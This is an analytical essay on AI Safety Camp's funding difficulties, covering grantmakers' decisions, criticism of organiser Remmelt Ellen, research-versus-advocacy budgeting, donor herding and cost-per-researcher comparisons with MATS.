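In the comments on the funding case for edition 10, Ellen gave his own explanation for the lack of support from Open Philanthropy. He said it funded individuals making early career decisions, university courses, programs for young people it considered highly talented, and high-quality communication. The camp is not backed by a university and does not select heavily for talent, so the organisers had not applied to those programs. They had sent only the brief request in early 2023 to replace their FTX money, and that request failed. Open Philanthropy had not approached them about a separate grant either.

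Ellen had also heard that another training organisation, which he did not name, had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get its grant. He and Linsefors were not prepared to do that. Ellen suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy had not helped. Linsefors was nevertheless working on an application to an open call for projects that would build the field's capacity.

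The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team later confirmed on the EA Forum that the team had evaluated the camp in the past and decided against funding it. Someone had claimed that a grant to the camp would be political suicide for Open Philanthropy. The team head replied that the organisers' involvement in protests had not been a factor, and that protests alone would be quite unlikely to weigh heavily in any decision about a talent program.

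This comment comes from someone who took part in the decision, so it is much better evidence than anyone else's guess. It rules out one explanation without giving another. Ellen could still be right that the camp was a poor fit, but the word "evaluated" suggests the team did more than check whether the camp belonged in one of its programs. It is also unclear whether the comment was about the 2023 request or a later application.

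The organisers would need to know why Open Philanthropy declined before they could do anything about it. If the problem was fit, they would have to change whom the camp is for, which they don't want to do. If Open Philanthropy had the same doubts about the projects as Habryka, they could choose and support projects more carefully. Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 to a project from edition 8, so it did not think everything that came out of the camp was weak.

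### SFF's 2024 round

The organisers' summary of SFF's 2024 feedback, in their appeal for edition 11, contains no criticism of the camp. One person was "a big believer in this project" and wanted it to get a lot of support. The rest was a general explanation that SFF was dealing with about 100 projects, and that money had become tighter since Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong, which overlaps with AI safety.

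The round was large, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a total of $19.86 million, well above the $5 million to $15 million SFF had expected to distribute. It lists about 80 recipients. About 70 of them also appear to have had speculation grants, which guaranteed that the recommenders could consider a project in the main round. If the 100 competing projects were the ones with that guarantee, roughly 70% of them received something. Some of the awards were below $10,000. Competition therefore explains a small award better than it explains no award.

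The recommenders did fund other training programs, awarding $639,000 to MATS, $294,000 to Apart Research and $72,000 to Impact Academy, which was then training people in India. They also awarded $184,000 to the AI Standards Lab and its partner, and $135,000 to a project arguing that very advanced AI cannot be made safe. Both projects had started at the camp, and their combined awards slightly exceeded the full budget for edition 10.

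Mowshowitz seems to be the only recommender in that round who published a reason that applies to the camp. He gave talent programs a low priority, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. They favoured MATS, but not the camp. He wrote in his 2025 post that he took the same approach that year, but SFF still awarded the camp $200,000. Either he made an exception or someone else in his group was more enthusiastic.

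### Leads and plans, or past results?

Of these reasons, only Habryka's is about the quality of the camp. He judged it by its leads and their plans, while Arb Research looked at outcomes for earlier participants.

It was reasonable for Habryka not to assume that the camp's earlier results would continue, because in 2023 it wasn't clear that the program still worked in much the same way. Arb had tracked careers only from before the camp changed its format, and it was too early to know how people from the new format would do.

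But the change may have been smaller than it seemed. The alumnus who had given the camp €5,000 thought that the 2022 camp, which he attended, was the only one with many established mentors. Habryka's complaints about mentoring in 2019 and 2021 support this. If the earlier camps helped people without much expert guidance, later ones could too.

Judging the leads and plans works if the evaluator can tell in advance which ones will succeed, and if participants benefit mainly when their project is good. Habryka's earlier experience with the camp gives some reason to doubt both assumptions. He had expected little from its research, but some of the alumni he surveyed in 2021 had benefited a great deal.

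Habryka has also made large grants for research he was not excited about. In the LTFF payout report that Bergal introduced, he explained a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. Habryka strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of research direction, but Turner had produced more insight than he thought the approach could yield. He thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, and that it was especially important to reward someone who had shown him to be partly wrong.

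He didn't give the camp the same benefit of the doubt, but the cases differ. Turner would be doing the next year's research himself, whereas most of the camp's leads change from one edition to the next, so good results under one group of leads are weaker evidence about the next group. The main thing that carries over between editions is the organisers' ability to find and improve projects, and in 2023 they had less time than usual for that.

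### What happened to the newer projects

Some results from the newer editions have since become available. By early 2025, AI Safety Camp had listed about $1.4 million in grants that its projects went on to receive.

| Edition in which the project began | Later grants |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $459,000 |
| 7 | $305,000 |
| 8 | $594,000 |
| 9 | $20,000 |

All the money for edition 8 went to one project, on policy for high-risk AI, which became the AI Standards Lab. SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund each gave it close to $200,000, and the donor network Nonlinear gave $10,000. This project, from early in the new format, received more money than everything from the first six editions combined.

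The grants for edition 7 are less useful evidence. They total exactly $305,000, the same amount that Ellen's own project on the limits of controlling AI had received, so they almost certainly went to an organiser rather than a newcomer. The two projects from edition 9 each received $10,000, with one of the grants coming from the LTFF, but the projects had finished less than a year before.

Later grants are a fair test because they show what funders thought of the camp's projects once there was work to judge. They suggest that the new format could still produce something valuable. But they don't contradict Habryka, who said he liked a small fraction of the projects. One great success among 14 projects would fit a camp with mostly weak projects and a few good ones.

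A critic in the January 2024 discussion tried to judge the camp's quality by its publications. Of the papers the organisers listed, he found only two from 2022 or later, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other in a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The alumnus replied that the list had only eight papers. That is about 1.5 a year up to 2021 and one a year in the two years after, too few for the difference to mean much.

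Ellen added that the organisers don't push teams to publish in selective venues, and that past camps had produced about 50 outputs, counting forum posts. Linsefors thought most of the value came from what people learned and went on to do. Another reader at first found the criticism helpful, but then decided that the lack of papers was not very surprising for an introductory program.

### Linsefors's replies

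Linsefors answered Habryka a year after his comment, when Austin Chen asked on Manifund whether the camp had become worse. She did not want to dismiss Habryka's opinion, but said it was "one opinion by one person". She thought it was normal for people in AI safety to be unexcited by most of others' work in the field. The camp had always hosted a wide range of work, and she wondered why this had not bothered him before. Her best guess was that the new format had led him to pay more attention to the projects, but she allowed that it might also produce projects he found less exciting.

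She also argued that the camp's openness explained both the projects he liked and those he disliked. Anyone reading the list will probably find most of the projects unpromising, but she expected people to disagree a lot about which ones were good.

If she is right about that disagreement, a low opinion from one evaluator is weak evidence against the camp. Her claim would be easy to check by asking several researchers to rate an edition's plans independently before the teams start. If they picked different favourites, the camp would have a good argument for its open approach, but if they mostly picked the same few, it would be hard to defend the other plans as a matter of taste. Neither the organisers nor the funders seem to have tried this.

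Even a funder who likes only a few projects could find the camp worth supporting, because it is cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that Habryka had liked three of the 26 projects in edition 9 (he did not give a number). On the lean budget of $58,000, he would have paid about $19,000 for each one he liked, half the LTFF's average grant of $38,000 at the time. This comparison assumes that the three projects would not have happened without the camp and that the other 23 did no harm. He might also reasonably have expected more from an average LTFF grant than from a three-month, part-time project.

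Far more people want to work on AI safety than there are places for them, and Linsefors's last reply was that many of them would learn more from a mediocre project than on their own. This is plausible for people who have only read about the subject, but less convincing for those who could have joined a better team or another program. The camp does not seem to know how many of its participants had that choice.

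### The case for a higher bar

Leong, the former project lead, wanted the organisers to filter projects more. He argued that they should insist on a strong theory of impact, an account of how the work would make AI safer. He thought this would help newcomers develop their own sense of how to think about impact, which he believed makes researchers much more valuable. His argument weakens Linsefors's claim that people learn even on poor projects, because participants may also learn poor judgment from them.

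Linsefors replied that the camp already required a theory of impact that made sense, as one of its main criteria. The disagreement is therefore about how strict that requirement should be. She had said in the earlier discussion that she accepted a theory if it held up under some reasonable and consistent set of assumptions, even if she didn't share them, so a plan could pass and still be unlikely to work.

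The former participant with fundraising experience in Hungary also thought the bar was probably too low, but for a different reason. Although grantmakers understand that a few big successes can justify many failures, the worst projects lower the camp's prestige, which may deter the most competent potential leads. The former participant suggested that people whose proposals fell short could instead lead study groups using a good existing curriculum, such as the one that ARENA, a selective technical training program, publishes online.

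The former participant had not studied the projects and was relying on what knowledgeable people had said. Some of those people may have been repeating each other, or Habryka, so the participant's account should count as only a little additional evidence that the projects are weak.

Linsefors was not interested in competing for prestige. Well-known researchers can find collaborators through MATS, SPAR or a post on LessWrong, and she wanted the camp to start worthwhile projects that would not otherwise happen. She also wanted more evidence that restructuring the camp would bring in money before doing it, and she invited funders to get in touch. The camp still attracted at least one established researcher, Abram Demski, who led a project in edition 10.

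Some people think a less selective program is unnecessary because MATS and similar programs already take the best applicants. Linsefors answered that this follows only if only top talent matters and selective programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She doubted the first assumption and found the second absurd, noting that some people attend MATS after the camp. She makes a good case for having programs like the camp, but a grantmaker could accept it and still believe that the next dollar would do more good at MATS.

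A stricter standard would save the camp little money, since an extra project costs it only about $3,000. The greater loss from a weak project is its team's time. A team of four puts in about 560 hours over an edition, so even a small improvement in choosing projects could justify a lot of an organiser's time.

A higher bar would also exclude some projects that turn out well. Ariel Gil of the AI Standards Lab thought the camp's bar was not too low, because volunteers can start on promising ideas that "might not meet a funding bar initially" and attract money once they have results. His own project is the best example, but nobody hears from the leads of projects that failed. The organisers could reduce the risk of rejecting good projects by first giving borderline leads more help. They have partly done this since edition 9, but two organisers can give each project only limited help.

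## Did the organisers' views and the camp's structure put donors off?

Some donors have said Remmelt Ellen's views or conduct stopped them from giving to AI Safety Camp, and Linda Linsefors agrees that his image makes the camp harder to fund. People have also blamed the camp's funding problems on its single budget for research and advocacy, its poor communication with funders, and donors' tendency to copy one another.

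### Ellen's public positions

Ellen wants companies to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, because he believes nobody could keep it safe over the long term. On his Manifund profile, he describes his technical research as explaining why the problem of controlling AGI would be unsolvable. On his EA Forum profile, under the name Remmelt, he says he has left effective altruism because of its "overreaches". Many of the camp's likely donors belong to that movement.

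He has publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AGI companies. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's funding case for edition 10, he stood by the criticism but admitted that it was "quite in your face" and that people could associate such criticism with the camp. He wanted to word it more carefully in future.

Some donors disagree with Ellen's aims. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, commented on AI Safety Camp's edition 11 appeal that he disliked the polarisation he thought the stop/pause agenda brought, and that he might even favour getting AGI sooner. Ellen replied that slower development would give alignment researchers more time, and that asking for it didn't have to be polarising. In another discussion, a former participant who had somewhat enjoyed the camp said they could no longer support it because of Ellen's campaigns against AI art and for stopping AI. They valued technical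 research but thought the campaigning probably made the camp harmful overall.

### Doubts about his judgement

Thomas Kwa raised a different objection in the comments on AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal. Ellen kept sharing writing by Forrest Landry on why AGI could not be controlled, and Kwa was 90% sure it was crankery. He cited a similar opinion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and a post that readers had voted down to −46. Some of the camp's projects were directly about these ideas. Kwa later added that he did not mean to attack Ellen's character and that Ellen might have contributed a lot to the camp's success, but he doubted whether Ellen could tell good research from bad.

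Ellen answered that Anders Sandberg, a long-time research collaborator, had spent six hours discussing the argument, and that SFF had given Landry $170,000. He asked people to judge the reasoning rather than its reception. Kwa had not studied Landry's work because he found it hard to read and expected it to be wrong. Ellen said he understood this, but he thought even a 5% chance that alignment cannot work was worth investigating, since it would change what the whole field should do. He also apologised for sharing some of the posts, which were too unpolished to guide readers through the argument. A summary he wrote later got a much better reception.

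Kwa's doubt matters less if Ellen does not choose the research projects. In edition 9, Ellen and Linsefors each accepted projects for their own half of the program, and most of the projects were in Linsefors's half. She thinks alignment is probably possible, and said she didn't need to settle that question with Ellen to run a camp with him. One reader who had found Kwa's comment helpful later gave Kwa's criticism of Ellen less weight for this reason. Linsefors then left, but she vouched for Robert Kralisch, who took over the research proposals.

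The most direct evidence that Ellen's reputation cost the camp money comes from a discussion of the January 2025 appeal. A commenter whom others called Oliver, almost certainly Oliver Habryka, thought it reasonable to want to stop AI, but he found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and thought Ellen made false claims with great confidence. He said this was his main reason for not supporting the camp, and that he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. The appeal had raised about $6,000 by then, and still needed $9,000 to reach its minimum or $34,000 to fund an official edition.

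A year earlier, Habryka had attributed the LTFF's refusal to the quality of the projects and their leads. The two explanations are compatible, but a donor who read only the earlier one would not have known how much Ellen himself affected Habryka's judgement.

Ellen asked the commenter for specifics and objected that people were judging him in public without first discussing the disagreement with him. The commenter replied that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback. Lucius Bushnaq, the alumnus who had given €5,000, was one of them. He had argued with Ellen about control during the 2022 camp and found the exchange draining, but still liked and respected him afterwards. Bushnaq thinks Ellen is wrong about the technical question but has supported the camp anyway.

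Bushnaq also said that Ellen was already posting such material in 2022, when the camp was excellent, and had not changed since. The commenter thought Ellen had changed and that the camps run since then had a negative record, though he wasn't very confident of this. Ellen's most criticised posts appeared in early 2023, soon after FTX collapsed and around the time the camp began relying on project leads, so any of the three could explain why support fell afterwards.

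The same commenter had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join the camp because of Ellen. Linsefors said she would be surprised if the effect was significant. Applications had just risen by 65%, so Ellen cannot have deterred most people, but the total could have risen even if a few strong candidates stayed away.

Ellen's views have also brought in money. SFF gave $305,000 to his project on the limits of controlling AI, more than it awarded the camp in 2025. Two of the first three donors to that autumn's Every.org appeal gave specifically to projects to stop or pause AI development.

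### Could donors give anonymously?

Linsefors wrote that Ellen's image was the only thing the organisers knew was getting in the way of funding. She didn't say how they knew, but she had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem involving a colleague and friend. She also said that there would be no camp without him. Other organisers come and go, and she estimated that without someone committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of dying out each year. At that rate, it would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting the seven years from its first edition to 2025. Her estimate is informal, but a donor who wants the camp without Ellen should take seriously the risk that it wouldn't survive his departure.

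She suggested that worried donors give anonymously, as some already had. This helps people who like the camp but don't want to be associated with Ellen, but it doesn't address Chen's doubts about the agenda or Kwa's doubts about Ellen's judgement. It is also little use to grantmakers that publish their grants. Open Philanthropy has said that the organisers' protests were not why it declined.

Donors could not remain fully anonymous if they wanted SFF to match their gifts. Anonymous giving also hurts a program whose donors watch one another, because people who read the public criticism of the camp can't see which respected donors support it.

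### One budget for research and advocacy

In early 2025, the former participant who had raised money for AI safety groups in Hungary published an essay about why the camp was hard to fund. The participant thought its results were excellent for the money, and blamed its funding trouble on how the organisers presented and structured the program, including the stipends, the low bar for projects, Ellen's image and a single budget for very different kinds of work.

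The former participant explained why donors might want separate budgets by comparing the camp to a charity that provides both mosquito nets and cataract surgery. Donors to such a charity could reasonably ask to fund only one. The two groups in Hungary raised money from different funders while sharing one operations team, so separate fundraising can work without duplicating all the staff. The camp could do the same, or Ellen could move the advocacy projects into an organisation of his own.

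Mixing the two may also deter some project leads. The former participant pointed out that a government employee might take a risk by leading a research project at an organisation that also supports campaigns to pause AI.

Ellen replied that he didn't want the team to split into factions, each raising money for its own side. He would be uncomfortable if he and Kralisch ended up with different pay because one area was more popular with donors. Each organiser also spent at least half their time on communication and operations for the whole program, so tying salaries to an area made little sense. Linsefors doubted that "pretending to be two different programs" would help much.

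Earmarking within one budget gives donors less control than they might expect. Suppose the camp has $60,000 in unrestricted money and plans to spend $40,000 on research projects and $20,000 on stop/pause projects. If someone then gives $5,000 for research only, the organisers can spend it on research and move $5,000 of their unrestricted money to stop/pause projects. Research still gets $40,000, while stop/pause projects get $25,000. The restriction limits the organisers only if research-only gifts exceed what they would have spent on research anyway. There is no sign that they have done this, but a donor with strong objections to advocacy would need separate accounts to rule it out.

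Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, raised a concern that separate accounts would not resolve. Commenting on the January 2024 appeal, he noted that three of the four projects in Ellen's area involved communication, politics or advocacy. He feared that these projects, if done badly, would make people in AI safety look uninformed or careless, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's views were in the field. He would have preferred, for example, a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data, rather than an attempt to organise them. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good overall.

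Ellen answered that he had carefully limited the scope of each project. The one on political messaging would assess possible campaigns aimed at the US Congress but not run any. He had considered it borderline and approved it only on condition that the lead recruited people with experience in policy communication, which the lead did.

Donors who only skimmed the camp's website may also have overestimated how much of the program was advocacy, because the site listed the stop/pause projects first. Linsefors had suggested this order to give them more attention, because she thought too few people were speaking up for slowing AI down. Ellen told Chen that the 2024 and 2025 editions each had about five stop/pause projects and about five times as many others. By edition 11, stop/pause projects had risen to about a third of the total, so Chen's objection would apply more strongly now.

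The camp had offered to earmark gifts before the essay appeared. In its funding case for edition 10, it told donors it could reserve their money for whatever they wanted, and in January 2025 it made a similar offer to anyone giving more than $15,000. The camp made the option much clearer in its Every.org appeal, where it told donors whether to contact Ellen or Kralisch.

If donors had been holding back because they could not fund research alone, some of them should have used this option, but none had by the time the appeal had raised $20,000. Three donors are too few to prove much, and people who distrust Ellen's judgement might not give to a program he coordinates even if they could earmark the money. Still, the early results suggest that earmarking appealed more to Ellen's supporters than to the research donors the former participant had in mind.

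For edition 12, Ellen returned to a single appeal for the whole camp, but listed Kralisch as the contact for research and himself as the contact for stop/pause projects. He also wrote that the camp was looking into more work on slowing down AI.

A shared budget could also cause trouble with grantmakers. Habryka told Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations in its 2026 round, which affected about 25 of them. He did not mention the camp, and he was planning a competing platform at the time. The camp has relied on speculation grants more than once, and if SFF ever classed it as an advocacy organisation, its research projects could lose that money as well.

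### Little contact with funders

The organisers have conceded that they spent too little time networking and explaining themselves to funders, partly because Ellen did nearly all the fundraising. Linsefors finds grant applications too distressing to take on. In 2021, she and a colleague asked the LTFF to fund their work at another organisation, and it agreed to pay only the colleague's salary. By her account, the committee had decided that it didn't like her personally. She left AI safety for a year afterwards. She was grateful to Ellen for hiring her when grantmakers did not want to support her.

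The camp's fundraising therefore depended on the person whose image most hindered it. In 2024, however, Ellen said that Linsefors was working on an application to Open Philanthropy, so she may have been willing to make an exception. Kralisch could take over some of this work, but he was still new in January 2025.

The camp is also easy to misunderstand. The former participant had been on a team but still got many things wrong in a draft of the essay, and thought that other people often did not know the reasons for the camp's decisions. People often wrongly assume that the camp is trying to do the same thing as MATS. The former participant suggested including answers to common objections in each funding appeal. Linsefors said it was hard to guess what people would misunderstand, but the discussion had prompted the organisers to start writing something like this.

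She was less receptive to a suggestion that the camp make its website look more professional. The organisers had recently moved it to Google Sites because that took the least effort, and she expected a better-looking site to need more maintenance. Someone from another AI safety group replied that their group's site had taken about 10 hours to set up. That much of an organiser's time would cost about $400, which one extra donor could easily cover, though Linsefors was right that maintenance would add to the cost.

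Ellen is also wary of polish because he thinks it attracts people who mainly want admiration or influence. He likes the name "AI Safety Camp" because it does not sound prestigious and so keeps them away. The name may also put off some donors who have little time and use prestige as a sign of quality.

He can also be unusually frank with donors. Replying to Chen, who had just made a small gift, he mentioned that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind and wrote that this "would be a reason not to donate to us". Donors who share his worries about those companies may trust him more for saying so, but others might wonder why he was arguing against his own appeal.

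Better communication would probably have helped most with people like Chen, who had no direct knowledge of the camp. It might also have helped with SFF, whose application form Chen called the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka said applicants who forget one part cannot get a grant. Poor communication is a less convincing explanation for Habryka's own refusal, because he had known the camp since 2019 and had surveyed its alumni.

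### When donors copy one another

Chen's comment on the edition 11 appeal shows how one refusal can lead to another. Explaining why he was giving only a small sum, he wondered whether other donors' lack of interest meant that the camp was getting worse, "as Oli [Habryka] claims", or was just bad at fundraising. Apart from his doubts about the stop/pause agenda, his hesitations came from what other people had said or done.

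Another donor, Jason, replied that he was puzzled too. Later readers could see two hesitant donors, but Jason had added no new information about the camp.

Donors can sensibly learn from other people's refusals. In his 2025 post on nonprofits, Mowshowitz wrote that the most obviously good opportunities have probably been funded already, so donors should be somewhat suspicious of those that remain. He advised people to give where they have local knowledge, particularly if they know why others have not given. He also worried about donors leaving too many decisions to large institutions.

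How much a donor should learn from the evaluators' decisions depends on whether they judged independently. Suppose a donor in early 2024 initially thinks the camp is equally likely to be good or weak. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a grantmaker turns down 80% of weak programs and, because money is short, 40% of good ones. Each independent refusal then doubles the odds that the camp is weak. The last column assumes that SFF later funds 60% of good programs and 20% of weak ones, so a grant from SFF divides those odds by three.

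| How the donor counts the refusals | Chance the camp is weak | After SFF's 2025 grant |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy judged independently | 89% | 73% |
| One evaluator decided for both LTFF and SFF | 80% | 57% |
| The same, and Open Philanthropy declined only because of poor fit | 67% | 40% |

This example starts from invented percentages and leaves out SFF's mixed decision in 2024 and one SFF recommender's ties to the camp. But the second row is closest to what the organisers reported, since Habryka was the main evaluator at both funds. The third row depends on Ellen's guess about Open Philanthropy, which may be wrong. If ten more people stay away only because they have heard about these refusals, the percentages should not change.

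Praise can spread in the same way, as when new donors read Mowshowitz's largely second-hand endorsement at the top of an appeal.

The former participant warned that funders might keep rejecting the camp because others had, with nobody quite knowing why, and asked them to publish their reasons. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team published some reasons, and the former participant promised to correct the essay. This helped, but the former participant's own view of the projects was second-hand, which shows how difficult it is to avoid deferring to others.

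Bushnaq thought donors should ignore the usual funders on this question. After talking to Linsefors, he had the impression that the funders had been very sceptical of the camp since before its first edition. At that time, most people told the organisers that training programs for AI safety were unnecessary, though such programs are now common. He believed that the camp had always produced excellent results on very little money, and that the funders had been wrong in the same direction "over and over".

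The grant record only partly supports him, since three grantmakers had funded the camp by mid-2022. Early sceptics were wrong about the need for training programs, but that does not show that Habryka was wrong about the project leads in 2023. Bushnaq still wanted to hear Habryka's view of the new appeal. Bushnaq's experience at the camp and that of his colleagues is better evidence than the opinion of someone who has only heard about the refusals. However, people who did well after the camp are more likely to be among his colleagues.

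## Is the camp good value for its cost?

AI Safety Camp is probably good value on a lean budget, as long as the people it brings into the field go on to do useful work. The case for a full budget with stipends is much weaker. In January 2024, Arb Research estimated that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each person who becomes an AI safety researcher because of it. This is the most careful published estimate, but it depends on the careers of eight people.

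### How Arb reached its estimate

Sam Holton, who led the study, surveyed participants from every edition so far, and about a tenth of them, 24 people, replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer a survey like this, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from editions 4 to 6.

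Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

This was how Arb allowed for people who would have become researchers anyway. It had no comparison group, such as applicants the camp had turned down, so some of the eight may not have needed the camp. But Arb also left out people the camp may have helped. It would not count an experienced AI researcher who switched to safety, or someone who took a policy job and never published.

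Arb settled on a rate of 5% to 10%, and thought there was a 70% chance that this was right for a camp run in the same way. It expected about 100 participants a year, and so five to ten new researchers, on the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The cost per new researcher would be $6,000 to $12,000 on the lowest budget and $30,000 to $60,000 on the highest. Arb used $12,000 to $30,000 as its main range.

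That choice is a little odd because it pairs the small budget with the low rate to get $12,000 and the large budget with the high rate to get $30,000, as if a better-funded camp would produce twice as many researchers. Using 7.9% for both budgets would give a range of about $7,600 to $38,000. Arb also applied a rate from older editions to budgets for future ones, which would use the newer format with project leads.

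The budgets cover organisers' salaries, software and, in the larger version, stipends, but leave out most of the value of participants' time. At a rate of 5% to 10% and edition 11's minimum of 140 hours each, participants put in 1,400 to 2,800 hours for every new researcher, or 35 to 70 weeks of full-time work. They learn something in return, but a donor who looks only at the budget will overlook the time they put in.

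The organisers called the range preliminary when they first quoted it in their January 2024 appeal, and Arb kept it in the full assessment. Linsefors said that in a second report, alumni who had attended several programs would say how much each had helped. Arb does not seem to have published that report, and the organisers left the range out of their appeal for edition 12.

### What an edition has to produce

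To match Arb's range, an edition on the $58,000 lean budget would have to produce two to five new researchers, or 1.5% to 3.7% of 130 participants. On the $313,000 full budget, it would have to produce 10 to 26, or 8% to 20%. At 7.9%, 130 participants would yield about ten. The cost per new researcher would then be well below Arb's range on the lean budget and at about the top of it on the full budget.

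The table shows the cost per new researcher under three ways of counting them, assuming 130 participants each time.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Lean, $58,000 | Edition 10's actual cost, $189,000 | Full, $313,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who first published after the camp (20.8%) | 27 | $2,100 | $7,000 | $12,000 |
| Only those without earlier research experience (7.9%) | 10 | $5,600 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
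| Only the four who called the camp pivotal in the survey (1.6%) | 2 | $28,000 | $91,000 | $150,000 |

The last row is very pessimistic, because it assumes the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't answer the survey. Even so, the lean edition stays within Arb's range. The full edition costs five times as much, so it would have to produce five times as many researchers to be equally good value, and there is little reason to think stipends have that much effect.

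All these rates come from small numbers. Even if the 101 people Arb tracked are typical of future participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

Unpaid work can also make the camp look cheaper than it is. Edition 9 had $99,000 for stipends, and its two organisers worked without pay. If it spent another $2,000 on software and produced ten new researchers, each cost about $10,000 in cash. Adding $56,000 for the organisers' unpaid work raises that to about $16,000. On the lean budget, which has no stipends, leaving out salaries would give a meaningless $200 per new researcher.

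If the lean budget covered a more realistic seven months of pay for each organiser, an edition would cost $100,000, or about $10,000 per new researcher, which is still below Arb's range.

### Is the camp 50 times cheaper than MATS?

The alumnus who said the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS was comparing the cost per participant. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in an appeal for its 2026 programs. With 130 participants, the camp would cost about $2,400 per person on the full budget and $450 on the lean one. An additional MATS fellow therefore costs about 17 times as much as a camp participant on the full budget and 91 times as much as one on the lean budget.

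Kidd's figure is plausible given what fellows receive. In summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For autumn 2026, it offered $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, a total of about $30,000 over ten weeks.

An additional MATS fellow probably costs less than an average one, because MATS has already paid for much of its staff and office space. The fairer comparison is therefore with an additional camp participant. The camp expected that a third organiser would let it add participants for about $730 each, which makes MATS about 56 times as expensive, close to the alumnus's guess.

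The average MATS fellow may cost much more than $40,800. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, or more than $100,000 for each of the roughly 200 fellows MATS supports in a year. Some of that money was probably for expansion or later years, so this isn't a reliable cost per fellow. About 96% of the donations came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. A private donor who gives $5,000 is therefore likely to affect the camp's plans more than MATS's.

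### Why a cheap place is not a cheap result

MATS fellows work full-time with an experienced mentor, so they should get more out of the program than people who spend ten hours a week on a camp project. The alumnus thought the camp had less impact than MATS but was clearly worth continuing at its price.

At Arb's rate of 7.9%, the money needed for one additional MATS fellow would pay for about seven new researchers through a lean camp, or 1.3 through a full one. At the pessimistic rate of 1.6%, it would pay for 1.5 through a lean camp, or 0.3 through a full one. A donor who values one additional MATS fellow as much as two of the camp's new researchers would therefore get better value from MATS than from the full camp. The lean camp would still be better value than MATS unless the true rate is close to the pessimistic one.

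Judging MATS by how many people it brings into the field would be unfair, because that isn't its main aim. Kidd told Arb that much of its impact comes from speeding up people who might have become AI safety researchers anyway. He thought they would otherwise take much longer to become competent, because good mentors are scarce. Arb had no comparable estimate of how many researchers MATS produces.

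Many people also attend more than one program. One commenter on Arb's assessment had left a job and spent four months on a camp project and related study, then went through MATS and received funding for independent research. If someone like this needed both programs, each could correctly claim credit for one additional researcher, but adding up their claims would count the same person twice.

Kidd mentioned Shapley values, a mathematical way to divide credit among contributors to a result. If a result needs two programs, each gets half the credit. If all the camp's new researchers had also needed a second program, the camp's cost per researcher would double from $30,000 to $60,000, based on its full budget.

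Credit for Apollo Research, for example, is hard to divide. The camp lists both of Apollo's founders among its alumni, while MATS quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn is almost certainly also the alumnus who estimated that the camp was 50 times cheaper. Lucius Bushnaq, who also works at Apollo, gives the camp more credit. He wrote under the funding case for the camp's edition 10 that he knew of no other formal program that could have replaced the camp for him.

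### What if they would have succeeded anyway?

Commenting on Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025), John Salter suggested that funders would want to know what participants would have done without the camp. The camp recruits people who are already interested in AI safety, so many would probably have found another way into the field. In Arb's survey, twice as many people reported a nudge as reported a decisive change.

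If the camp brings someone into the field a year sooner, the field still gains a year of work, though not a whole career. Arb did not count this benefit, or the camp's help to researchers who were already established.

Some participants learn at the camp that research doesn't suit them. Arb's method counts people who sensibly decide to do something else as failures, but an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors before the format changed considered this discovery a kind of success. The researcher concluded that the camp was mostly useful for testing whether the work suited people and for giving them something to show employers. Linsefors later said this fitted her view very well.

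Someone also has to pay the new researchers. Arb estimated that funding one costs grantmakers about $80,000 a year, so the camp's share is small compared with even the first year's salary. If the field is short of money rather than people, training more researchers will do little good. Holton guessed that the field gains more from new researchers than from further funding for established ones, partly because companies and governments will pay some of their salaries. He acknowledged that this depends heavily on one's views about AI safety.

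Holton also estimated how much research the camp's new researchers would do. In a reply to a reader, he assumed that each one would cost $30,000 and work for ten years, which comes to 333 years of research per $1 million. He was comparing the camp with a model from the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit. Another commenter pointed out that this model discounts future work by 20% a year and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton cut his estimate to about 75 years and added that a three-year delay before people start would halve that. The total drop of almost nine tenths came from changing the assumptions, not from new information about the camp.

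### A few people may do most of the good

In the discussion of AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal, Thomas Kwa argued that evaluators should measure the total value of the research alumni produce instead of counting researchers, because a few people have most of the impact. Suppose the camp brings ten people into the field and one of them does as much good as the other nine together. If that person would have entered the field anyway, the number of researchers the camp added falls by only a tenth, while the value it added falls by half.

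Linsefors agreed that this mattered. She said it would count heavily against the camp if none of its alumni had been very successful. Some have been, but she was less certain how they would have done without the camp. Bushnaq also thought the number of researchers was a poor measure.

Arb did not judge the quality of anyone's research. It described Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight people it counted, and thought Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, had probably had the most impact. Both organisations do technical AI research. If these two are representative, the camp's new researchers are good enough for established organisations to hire, but eight people are too few to show how often the camp finds someone exceptional.

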